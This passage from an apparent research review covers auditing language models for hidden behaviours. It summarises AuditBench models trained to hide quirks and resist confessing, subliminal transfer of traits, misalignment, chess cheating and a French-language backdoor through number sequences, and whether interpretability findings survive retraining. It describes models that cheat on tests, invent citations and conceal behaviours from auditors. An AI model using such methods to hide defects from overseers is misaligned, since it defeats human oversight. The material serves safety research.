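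Researchers could test the effect of style directly by having the clean model rewrite the transcripts in its own words, keeping the quirk, and training another copy on the result. If style is the cause, detection should fall towards the students' level without any distillation. To test dilution, they could train students only on the teacher's answers that show the quirk. If the tools then detected the quirk easily in those students at the same quirk rate, rarity in the training data would be the better explanation. They could also measure how improbable each training set is under the clean model and check whether this predicts how well the tools do. The researchers have published their models, data and code, so other groups could run these tests.

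### Larger models with more worrying behaviours

Cake recipes in a model with a billion parameters are very different from deception in a commercial system. *AuditBench* comes closer to that case. Its 56 models are versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another invents citations when asked for sources on AI safety.

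The researchers installed each behaviour by training some models on chat transcripts that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown it. Because the models often confessed when asked, the researchers then trained them to resist confessing. One type of resistance training used evasive answers as examples to imitate, and a stronger type also used confessions as examples to avoid. Combining the two installation methods with the two types of resistance training gives four versions of each behaviour.

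The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a language-model agent that could chat with the target and, in most tests, use one extra tool. At the end, it listed ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for every model and tool.

Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker resistance training, and 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from transcripts and had the stronger training. In the easier group, tools that read or changed activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger resistance training, the same tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points compared with an agent that could only chat. The best tool overall used another language model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, without looking inside the target. It raised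 success from 35.5% to 58.0%.

The results for individual behaviours suggest why a good interpretability signal may not lead to a finding. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when a user discussed specific legislation. In the easier group, the agent found this in one of 16 runs using chat alone and in eight with sparse autoencoders added, because it used features about AI governance to decide what to ask. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the visible tests. The autoencoder again produced relevant features, about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A tool's usefulness therefore depends partly on whether the investigator can turn a clue into the right hypothesis.

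*AuditBench* shows the same dependence on training method in a model with 70 billion parameters, for behaviours that a safety team would care about. But as Szablewski and colleagues point out, the researchers did not match the four versions of each behaviour for strength. Some of the gap between 51.3% and 22.2% could come from differences in strength, or from how readily the models confessed, since models trained on documents confessed more often even after the resistance training.

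### Whether a model organism has its documented behaviour

We cannot safely assume that every organism shows its behaviour strongly, which would make matching less important. Before testing a new detection method on organisms from the AuditBench suite, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened 13 of them against criteria fixed in advance. These versions were built on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, and had learned from transcripts and received the stronger resistance training. On prompts meant to trigger the behaviour, an organism had to show it in more than half of its answers. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between its rate and ordinary Qwen's also had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points.

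Seven of the 13 models passed. Those that failed included the ones meant to favour Russia, flatter users, promote themselves, and agree with users' mistakes.

An organism that fails the screen may still have its behaviour. Some behaviours are subtle by design, and ordinary models flatter people too, which makes a flattering organism harder to tell apart from them. But if an organism barely shows its behaviour, a tool that finds nothing may have little to find, and a benchmark that counts this as a miss will understate the tool's sensitivity. The screen did not cover the 56 Llama models, all of which showed their behaviours more strongly than untrained Llama.

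Kane and colleagues then applied their method to the seven organisms that passed. They trained each one, and ordinary Qwen, on examples related to the hidden behaviour, but updated only a small random fraction of the trainable parameters. They reasoned that a model which already has a tendency needs less change to show it openly. The method separated all seven organisms from ordinary Qwen, most clearly when 10 to 20% of the parameters could change.

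That is encouraging, because this combination of training was the hardest to audit among the Llama models. But the auditor has to suspect a behaviour before collecting examples of it, and the screen had removed the organisms with weak or unclear behaviours. The researchers have not established how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

### From planted quirks to real models

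Szablewski and colleagues accept that their quirks are benign stand-ins and that their models are probably too small for sophisticated misbehaviour. Their results could therefore be too pessimistic. Lie detectors tended to work better on more capable models in Cooney and colleagues' tests, and other interpretability tools might also improve with scale.

Other considerations suggest that real faults would be harder to find. Blending altered only one late stage of training, and Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks that enter earlier to leave a fainter, more diffuse trace. AuditBench likewise warns that its narrow fine-tuning may make models easier to audit than ones whose bad behaviour emerged on its own. In the smaller study, the most realistic method was also among the hardest to detect, which supports this view, although this is one method tested on three quirks.

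The tools also depend heavily on the reference model. For the submarine model trained only on transcripts, the lens put 68.7% of its probability on related words when the researchers subtracted the reference, and about 0.001% when they looked at the quirky model alone. Oracle scores for the seven versions of the Italian-food quirk differed greatly with a reference but were roughly the same without one. When the researchers replaced the common ancestor with a closely related model that had gone through the normal preference stage, the logit-lens results changed widely, while the oracle and steering results were often similar.

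A customer-service model fine-tuned from an audited chat model has an obvious reference model, and so does a student whose developer kept its base model. Szablewski and colleagues note that many frontier models lack one. Subtracting the reference also removes anything the two models share, including faults.

An auditor who suspects a particular subject can make up for some of this. When the researchers also tried sparse autoencoders on Gemma, only one of 12 models gave a signal above the noise on general prompts, and only just, but all five submarine models did on prompts about military matters. The test used a single ready-made dictionary at one layer, so a better dictionary might do more. The result still fits those on hidden goals, where a probe worked well once someone had thought of the right question.

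When the developer plants known behaviours in copies of the phone model to measure a detector's sensitivity, the planting method could change the result severalfold. An estimate based only on behaviours planted with transcripts might be far too high for a fault the model picked up from ordinary training data or a teacher model. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on several quirks, installed by several methods at equal rates, and including students of preference-trained teachers as hard cases. A blended run took about four hours on four high-end processors, while fine-tuning a finished model took about half an hour on one.

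## Traits passed from a teacher model to its student through unrelated data

The distilled students in the previous experiments learned their quirks from answers that sometimes showed those quirks, so a developer could have searched the training data for submarines. Such a search can fail because students can also acquire a teacher's trait from unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

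### A love of cats, passed on in numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely follow the original procedure. They tell the teacher, "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." They then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, and discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The student, a fresh copy of the same model, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers and never sees the instruction about cats. The researchers then ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

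The effect can be very large. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the cat experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, and the student chose cats in 91.1% of its answers, up from 3.1% before training. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the cat instruction, chose cats in 2.9%, so training on numbers does not by itself create a preference for cats. Other animals are harder to pass on. Cloud and colleagues succeeded with only four animals in the open Qwen model: cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. Nief and colleagues added eagles, owls and wolves by training more weights with LoRA, but did not succeed with dolphins.

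Cloud and colleagues also found that training on numbers, code or reasoning from a misaligned teacher made students misaligned. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect for cheating. They used a chess task that a model can win only by hacking the game, for example by overwriting the position on the board. They made the teacher cheat in nearly every game by adding a direction to its activations, then had it write 100,000 number sequences. Students trained on these sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the cheating direction.

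A backdoor also passed from teacher to student. The teacher was trained to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and three students were trained on its number sequences, which contained no names and no French. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none of the others. The rate for individual students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%.

At each position, the chess and backdoor students learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens. This is a realistic form of distillation, but it carries more information than the numbers alone. When a student saw only the tokens the teacher had chosen, the backdoor still transferred, but it took 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and the student ended at 8.5%.

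### Why starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. Suppose a network has only two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at 1, and its trait grows stronger as the score 2*a* + *b* increases. A small step of training on the trait moves the teacher's weights to 1.2 and 1.1, which raises its score from 3 to 3.5.

The teacher and an untrained copy, the student, now receive an unrelated input on which the network outputs *a* − *b*. The student outputs 0 and the teacher 0.1. To close the gap, gradient descent (which changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error) raises the student's *a* to 1.05 and lowers its *b* to 0.95. The student's trait score is now 3.05, slightly closer to the teacher's, although this training did not involve the trait and *b* moved away from the teacher's value.

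The general argument has four steps:

1. Before imitation begins, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's only because trait training shifted the teacher's weights. Call that shift Δ.
2. If the shift is small, the outputs differ by *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how much each output changes with each weight.
3. The student's first step of imitation is then proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. Multiplying this entry by entry with Δ and adding up gives the squared length of *J*Δ, which cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher.
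4. If Δ was itself a small gradient step towards the trait, the student's step strengthens the trait too, or at worst leaves it unchanged.

Training can leave the student unchanged. On an input where the output is *a* − 2*b*, both networks give −1, so the student already matches the teacher and learns nothing. But a small training step cannot weaken the trait, whatever the inputs.

The guarantee holds only if the student and teacher start from the same weights. A student that starts with weights of 1.4 and 1 has a trait score of 3.8 and outputs 0.4 on the first input. Training it to match the teacher's output of 0.1 moves its weights to 1.25 and 1.15 and lowers its trait score to 3.65. Most of the gap between the two outputs came from the different starting weights, not from the trait.

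Real training violates the theorem's other assumptions. Zhang and Chen (2026) point out in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* that the theorem covers only the student's first update. Distillation takes many updates, and each one changes the weights and therefore how the outputs respond to the next update. In their small networks, students learned more as the teacher moved further from the shared starting weights, but beyond a certain distance they learned less.

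The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with optimizers that rescale each weight's update. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that plain gradient descent did not pass on traits in its language models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that plain gradient descent did pass on traits in a much smaller language model when the learning rate was far higher.

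The cat experiment differs from the theorem's setting in a more basic way. The theorem describes a teacher that acquired the trait through training, but the teacher in this experiment got it from an instruction, so its weights never changed and Δ is zero.

### Reading digits after training on noise

Cloud and colleagues' experiment with a small image classifier comes closer to the theorem's conditions. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated it 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The network takes an image of a handwritten digit and has 13 outputs, one for each digit and three with no meaning. The teacher trains only on the ten digit outputs, but its three spare outputs also change because they depend on the same inner layers.

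The student started from the same random weights as the teacher. It was trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on 60,000 images of random noise, and never saw a digit or a label. It then recognised 55% of the test digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Li, Ying and colleagues compared starting weights in a similar network, where a student reached 75.2% when it shared the teacher's starting weights and 9.5% when it didn't.

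Kitkana and Arora also checked whether the theorem's alignment lasts beyond the first step. In 78% of the student's steps, imitating the spare outputs also pushed the weights towards better digit recognition. The push was tiny, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.008, but it added up over training. When they removed it from every step, the student matched the spare outputs just as well but recognised only 10.1% of the digits, so it could imitate the teacher without picking up the trait. Removing the push required labelled digits, which identify the trait, and a developer worried about an unknown defect has no equivalent.

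### What carries the trait

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the trait transfer in the language-model experiments to rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. Ignoring those tokens during training mostly removes the transfer.

To find out what the student learns from the teacher's numbers, Blank and colleagues measured how the cat instruction shifted the teacher's average activations and how training shifted the student's. The two shifts became closely aligned, while students trained on ordinary numbers showed a similarity of only about 0.1. Removing the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the effect. Undoing the change along the learned direction in the student removed more than half of the trait. The method also predicted when a preference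 would not transfer. If adding an animal's direction to the model did not make it prefer that animal, students didn't acquire the preference either.

On this account, the direction makes the model talk about cats and also shifts its choice of numbers in ways that depend on accidental features of its weights. A copy of the model can reproduce those shifts by learning the direction, which makes it talk about cats too. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student made the trait transfer more strongly, which supports the idea that accidental connections matter.

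A single direction does not fully explain the transfer, though. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. The best single direction they found reached only 48.8%, and no instruction in the prompt came close.

Findings also differ on where in the numbers the signal lies. Cloud and colleagues shuffled the teacher's numbers across its answers, and the effect shrank sharply, which suggests that the signal lies in patterns within each sequence. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In small Pythia models, 40 to 92% of the effect survived, but in OLMo models only 5 to 36% did. A filter designed around one model's signal could therefore miss another's.

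Whether the trait shows up can depend on the system prompt used in the test. Nief and colleagues trained one student to continue numbers under a system prompt that began "You are ChatGPT". With the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers to preference questions. The rate was 0.9% with Qwen's standard prompt and 13.0% with no prompt, which is close to the untrained rate of 8.9%. The training prompt acts much like the trigger for an unintended backdoor, and a safety test that used a different system prompt would miss the trait.

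Nief and colleagues call this transfer a fragile by-product of LoRA because it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw it only with LoRA-style training. Tang and colleagues produced it by training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model, so LoRA isn't necessary, but their result may not hold for larger chat models.

### Students built on other models

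Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues found that letter-counting ability did not pass from a Qwen teacher to a Nemotron student. The student scored 9.5% after training on the teacher's answers, and its control scored 9.3%. Direct training brought the student to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

Later experiments found small effects where the earlier ones found none. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a test in which a Llama student and a Qwen student were trained on the same one million sequences of numbers, generated by a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Each result comes from a single run.

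Tang and colleagues tested separately the things that two models can share. They trained many students on numbers and counted those that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same finished Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
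| Same random weights before pretraining, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different random weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different random weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance cannot explain the results in any row, so the trait can pass between models that don't share weights, though the effect is much weaker. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability. In the OLMo family, sharing only the random weights from before pretraining gave no clear advantage, but sharing the finished model still did.

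That advantage largely disappeared in a different kind of distillation, in which the student writes ordinary text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage. Much of the preference may have passed through meaning, since the teacher gave the word a higher probability wherever it could plausibly have come next, even though bears never appeared in the text. In a related test, Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the comparison between teacher and student probabilities, and almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to a larger one.

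### What the teacher's audit says about the student

A clean dataset is therefore no evidence of a clean student when the teacher has a defect and the two share a base model. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that misalignment passed to students even when the students wrote all the training text and the teacher only scored it. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits can also pass through the scores of a model that judges the student's answers, although the student sometimes moved against the judge's preference. Filtering a dataset does not check for traits passed through these scores.

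Testing the student only for the teacher's known trait isn't enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared 30 colour preferences and found that students also came to prefer colours similar to the teacher's favourite, sometimes more strongly than the favourite itself.

The phone model is too small to share the chat model's starting weights, so an accidental signal hidden in numbers is less of a worry. But the phone model learns from ordinary answers, and traits can pass between model families through ordinary language. The risk would be greater if the developer had used the chat model's answers to train a fresh copy of the same base model the chat model was built from, as might happen when building the next version.

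Shared starting weights could also help the auditor, because the student may represent an inherited defect in the same way as its teacher. Three results support this. Blank and colleagues found that the student's learned direction was closely aligned with the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports identifying acquired traits from the change in the student's weights, using word directions from the base model, without access to the training data. Askin and colleagues found that students were most misaligned on the same kind of task as their teacher, such as giving advice, so an auditor who knows the teacher's defect knows where to test the student first.

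We can only infer that an audit of the teacher is more informative about a student with shared weights than about one without them. The researchers in these experiments knew the trait and could look for it. None of the experiments compared how well a probe or causal lever from an audit of the teacher worked on the two kinds of student. The letter-counting result also suggests that one direction may not capture a more complex defect. Szablewski and colleagues found that distilled students are harder to interpret, but this doesn't resolve the question because their students never shared a base with their teachers.

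The inference from teacher to student is weakest when the finding is that something is absent, such as a hidden trigger. If the teacher has no trigger, the student cannot inherit one from it, though it could acquire one elsewhere. But the shared weights that make the two models easy to compare also make the student more likely to inherit any trigger the audit missed. The same search could miss it again in the student for the same reason.

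## Models retrained from a different random start

In the subliminal-learning experiments, traits passed most easily to students that shared their teacher's starting weights. A developer can also build a successor to the chat model by training it again from scratch, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Researchers call this training with a new seed, after the number that fixes a run's random choices.

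An auditor could record one finding about the original chat model as a location (head 5 in layer 20 detects harmful requests), as a function (some head detects harmful requests) or as a direction (a certain pattern in the activations at layer 20 signals a harmful request). Even if all three are true of the original model, any of them could be false of the retrained one.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

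In very small networks, researchers can work out most of the computation and compare it between training runs. They often use modular addition, which is how people add hours. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because the count starts again after 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12.

Many of the networks arranged the numbers in a circle. In a 12-number version, each step is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The network stores these positions as points, which on a circle of radius 1 are (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3.

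The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found in similar networks, adds the angles. The sum of 300° and 90° is 390°, which is 30° past a full turn, and that is the position of 1. Because the network has points and not angles, it has to multiply the coordinates of one point by those of the other:

- 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87
- 0.5 × 1 + (−0.87) × 0 = 0.5

The result, (0.87, 0.5), is the point at 30°.

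The Pizza algorithm averages the same two points, which gives (0.25, 0.07), inside the circle at an angle of 15°. Doubling the angle gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. The doubling is necessary because pairs with the same sum can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. For example, 5 + 8 also makes 1, but their midpoint is at 195°, directly opposite the midpoint of 10 and 3. Doubling 195° gives 390°, which is the same angle as 30°. All the pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the disc divides into slices, with one pair of opposite slices for each answer.

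Unlike Clock, Pizza has trouble with pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. On a circle of 12 numbers, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still hard to tell apart. The networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle can be closer together on another.

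Both algorithms score every possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* and choose the one with the highest score. If *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, here 30°, Clock's score on one circle is cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). Pizza's score is Clock's score multiplied by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|. Clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 for both 10 + 3 and 5 + 8, while Pizza gives it 0.26 for the first sum and 0.71 for the second.

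*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling step by running every possible input through the layer that performs it, but did not explain how the layer does it.

### What tells them apart, and what favours each

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to sort networks automatically. Gradient symmetricity compares the effects of nudging the first number's point and the second's. If the network averages the two points, as in Pizza, the effects are the same and the measure is close to 100%. If it multiplies them, the effect of nudging one point depends on the other, so the measure is lower. Distance irrelevance divides the typical variation in correct answers' scores among sums with the same difference *a* − *b* by their variation among all sums. A value near 0 means that the difference almost determines the score, as Pizza's formula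 predicts.

| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention (Pizza) | 99.37% | 0.17 |
| Ordinary attention (Clock) | 33.36% | 0.85 |

Both networks get every sum right when intact, but they differ when some of their circles are removed. When Zhong and colleagues kept only three circles, the ordinary transformer still got every sum right, while the constant-attention network got 91.4%. With only one circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8% and failed completely at certain values of *a* − *b*.

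The two networks differ only in their attention. In the constant-attention network, every position contributes equally to every other, while ordinary attention lets the network vary how much each position contributes. The network can use this to multiply one input by another, as Clock requires. Pizza needs only absolute values, which the other layers can compute easily because they turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged.

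The researchers blended the two kinds of attention in different proportions to find where networks change from one algorithm to the other. Networks with more ordinary attention tended to learn Clock, and those with less tended to learn Pizza, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn Clock. Some networks near the boundary may use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

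These results suggest that for most networks, the developer's choices mattered more than the random start. A copy retrained with the same settings would probably use the same algorithm, unless those settings were close to the boundary between algorithms, where different starting weights could change which one it learned. But a developer who also widened the model could change its algorithm without changing its accuracy.

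Clock and Pizza are not the only possibilities either. By the researchers' strict criterion, only 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Others arranged them in lines or looping three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for later study.

### One algorithm at a higher level

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza are two implementations of the same algorithm. They compare them to two search programs that carry out the same plan but compile to different code because one uses a linked list and the other a queue.

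The plan resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result in arithmetic. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits the number to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on, so it must be 10. This works because 91 is 7 × 13, but 59 is prime and has no such factors.

According to McCracken and colleagues, the networks use an approximate version that doesn't need factors. Each neuron responds to a group of numbers that are close together on one circle. One circle in Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network moves 17 places for each increase of 1. The nearest neighbours of 10 on that circle are 3 and 17, because seven moves of 17 make 119 places, one more than two full turns of 59. The next nearest are 55 and 24. Another circle moves 3 places at a time, and the four numbers nearest to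 10 on it are 30, 49, 50 and 29. If one neuron on each circle responded only to 10 and its four nearest numbers, 10 would be the only number both neurons responded to. Real neurons respond to more numbers and with varying strength, so the network adds up evidence from several circles.

The paper also estimates how many circles a network needs. Let *n* be the number of positions on the clock, *m* the number of circles, chosen at random, and *δ* the margin by which the right answer must beat every wrong one, as a share of its own score. The network achieves that margin with probability at least *ρ* if

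*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*ρ*)) / (ln(π/*δ*) − 1).

With a 10% margin and a 90% probability, 59 positions require five circles and 5,900 require only nine. When McCracken and colleagues trained Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention, the number of circles did grow roughly with the logarithm of *n*.

They also found that nearly all first-layer neurons followed simple waves in every kind of network they studied. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves generally kept accuracy at 100% in networks of up to four layers. The fit was less neat in deeper transformers, whose later layers needed an extra kind of wave. Some one-layer networks learn all 29 possible circles for 59 positions, but adding a layer or a trainable representation of the inputs cuts this to a handful. The researchers cannot explain this result, and they ask whether the networks are learning something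 significantly different that everyone has missed.

If they are right, a finding can transfer at one level of description and fail at another.

| Finding | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| It combines evidence from several circles | True | True |
| It multiplies the inputs to add their angles | True | False |
| On a single circle, it scores nearly opposite pairs lower | False | True |
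| One of its circles moves 17 places at a time | Depends on the run | Depends on the run |

The most abstract description, in the top row, is the one that transfers, but stating findings only at that level leaves out details an auditor may need. McCracken and colleagues estimate how many circles are enough using a score formula without Pizza's extra factor, so the formula does not predict which sums a Pizza network will get wrong when damaged. Similarly, two models that both "combine several signs of harm" could be vulnerable to quite different jailbreaks.

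### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

In the cases so far, the original network had a single correct description that an auditor could compare with its successor's. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found that even a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each can have more than one correct description. They trained the network to compute XOR (1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise).

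A network could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both formulas give the right answer for all four input combinations, but they use different intermediate steps. Only a network using the first has a part that signals when both inputs are on.

The researchers looked for explanations in two ways. The first was to list every possible circuit in the network and run each on its own, which found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logical operation such as "and" or "or", and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. The second was to start from two candidate formulas and search for neurons that behaved like their intermediate steps. They tested each match by changing the neurons' activations and checking that the output changed as the formula predicted.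 This gave 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each formula.

Many explanations describe the same algorithm in different neurons, and Méloux and colleagues count these as incompatible, so the network does not contain 45,543 different algorithms. But the two formulas are different, and the same network passes the test for both.

As each hidden layer grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the formula-first method. No network had only one circuit explanation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the counts, up to about four operations. Language models also learn many tasks at once, which could reduce their number of explanations, but they are vastly larger than these networks.

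The researchers also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could not list every circuit in it, so they searched only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

A failed transfer is hard to interpret when a model contains many circuits for the same behavior. Suppose an auditor finds one of 85 circuits in the original model and a different one in the retrained model. The auditor may conclude that retraining changed the mechanism, even if both models contain both circuits and the search happened to return different ones. An auditor can guard against this by running the search several times on the original model with different settings. If those results differ from each other as much as the results from the two models do, the comparison gives no evidence that retraining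 changed the mechanism.

One view Méloux and colleagues discuss is that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts what the model does or lets someone control it. For example, if removing a direction stops deception, an auditor can use it even if removing another direction would also work. The view is less suited to claims that a behavior has been removed. The 85 circuits must overlap heavily because there are only six hidden neurons, so disabling one would probably damage most of the others. A large model has more room for separate circuits, which could keep producing the behavior after one is disabled.

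### One hundred copies of BERT

Language models are too large for researchers to list every circuit, but their behaviour can show that retraining changed something. The 100 BERT models from the first section scored nearly the same on the standard test, and any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of its examples on average. The harder set includes cases, such as the one about the doctor and the lawyer, that test whether a model wrongly assumes that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. Accuracy on those cases ranged from 5% to 55% across the models, while guessing would get 50%.

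McCoy and colleagues started all 100 models from the same trained BERT and changed only the starting weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the training examples. They expected even more variation if someone also repeated the original training, as the chat model's developer would.

The split in behaviour corresponds to a split inside the models. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group that used sentence structure and did relatively well on the harder cases, and another that relied on something like a list of the words present and failed badly. Juneja and colleagues later grouped the same 100 models by their weights. Roughly, two models belong together if one can move between their weights without passing through much worse models. This gave essentially the same two groups.

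Suppose an auditor had examined one of the models that used structure and reported that it works out who did what to whom. That claim about function would have been false of many of the other 99 models, even though they all performed about the same on the standard test. The harder test revealed the difference, and running it takes far less work than examining the internals of 100 models. But McCoy and colleagues had designed it to expose a shortcut they already suspected. A developer can run old safety tests of this kind on a retrained model to learn whether known shortcuts have appeared, but not whether new ones have.

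There is some evidence that such splits are common. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which calls for more research on how models develop during training, cites work in which random variation produced clusters of models that generalised differently and had different internal mechanisms. This happened when training was near the point at which an ability emerges. *Position* also notes that most circuit studies examine a single model, so researchers usually don't know whether the circuit exists in a model trained from another seed.

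### When a head forms, and where

Few developers release several seeds of a language model, but the Pythia family is an exception. Trott used nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, to study how attention heads that look mainly at the preceding token develop. Each head's score was the share of its attention that went to the previous token, averaged across positions. Trott scored every head on ten short stories at 16 points during training, then plotted each model's highest score at each point.

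The curves were very similar. In most models the score rose sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. The average correlation between curves was 0.99 for models of the same size with different seeds and 0.95 for models of different sizes. These figures overstate the agreement somewhat, because correlation ignores how high a curve rises, and any two curves that start low and climb at about the same time will correlate strongly. Trott found that in larger models the heads appeared a little earlier, and their scores climbed faster and peaked higher.

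The heads' positions varied much more. In the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, the heads showed only some tendency to appear in the middle layers.

A location such as "head 5 in layer 20" is therefore a poor way to record a finding for reuse on a new seed, even for a component as simple and useful as this one. The finding that some head has this attention pattern carried over better, since every seed developed such a head, and an auditor can find it by scoring all the heads again. But Trott measured only the heads' attention patterns, not what the heads contribute to the model's predictions. The experiment supports the claim that a similar pattern will appear in a new seed, and only suggests that the pattern will have the same function.

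The timing result would help a developer who saves copies of the model during training. If a component that mattered to the old audit formed at about 2 billion tokens, the developer could check whether it forms at the same point in the new run. This check makes sense for mechanisms that help predict text, but Trott's experiment gives no evidence that a hidden trigger would form at the same point in both runs.

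### Neurons that recur, and neurons that don't

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested location at the finer scale of individual neurons. A neuron is a unit in the layers between a transformer's attention steps, and it outputs one number per token. The researchers recorded every neuron's output on 100 million tokens in five seeds of the same model. For each neuron in one seed, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose output correlated most strongly with its own.

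Some correlation arises by chance, especially with thousands of candidates. To measure how much, they repeated the search on random mixtures of neurons and subtracted the resulting average correlation from the neuron's own. Suppose a neuron's best matches in the four other models have correlations of 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, which average 0.8. If the best matches among the mixtures average 0.2, the excess is 0.6. They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, but acknowledged that they had no principled reason for choosing this threshold.

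In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified as shared across seeds. The share was nearly the same in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and 4.16% in GPT2-small. The researchers considered models with the same design and training data but different seeds the most favourable case, so they expected the result to be a rough upper limit on what models with larger differences would share.

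A neuron named in an audit report is therefore unlikely to have a clear counterpart in the retrained chat model. However, a neuron's closest match tended to be at a similar depth, so an auditor searching for a counterpart would know roughly where to start.

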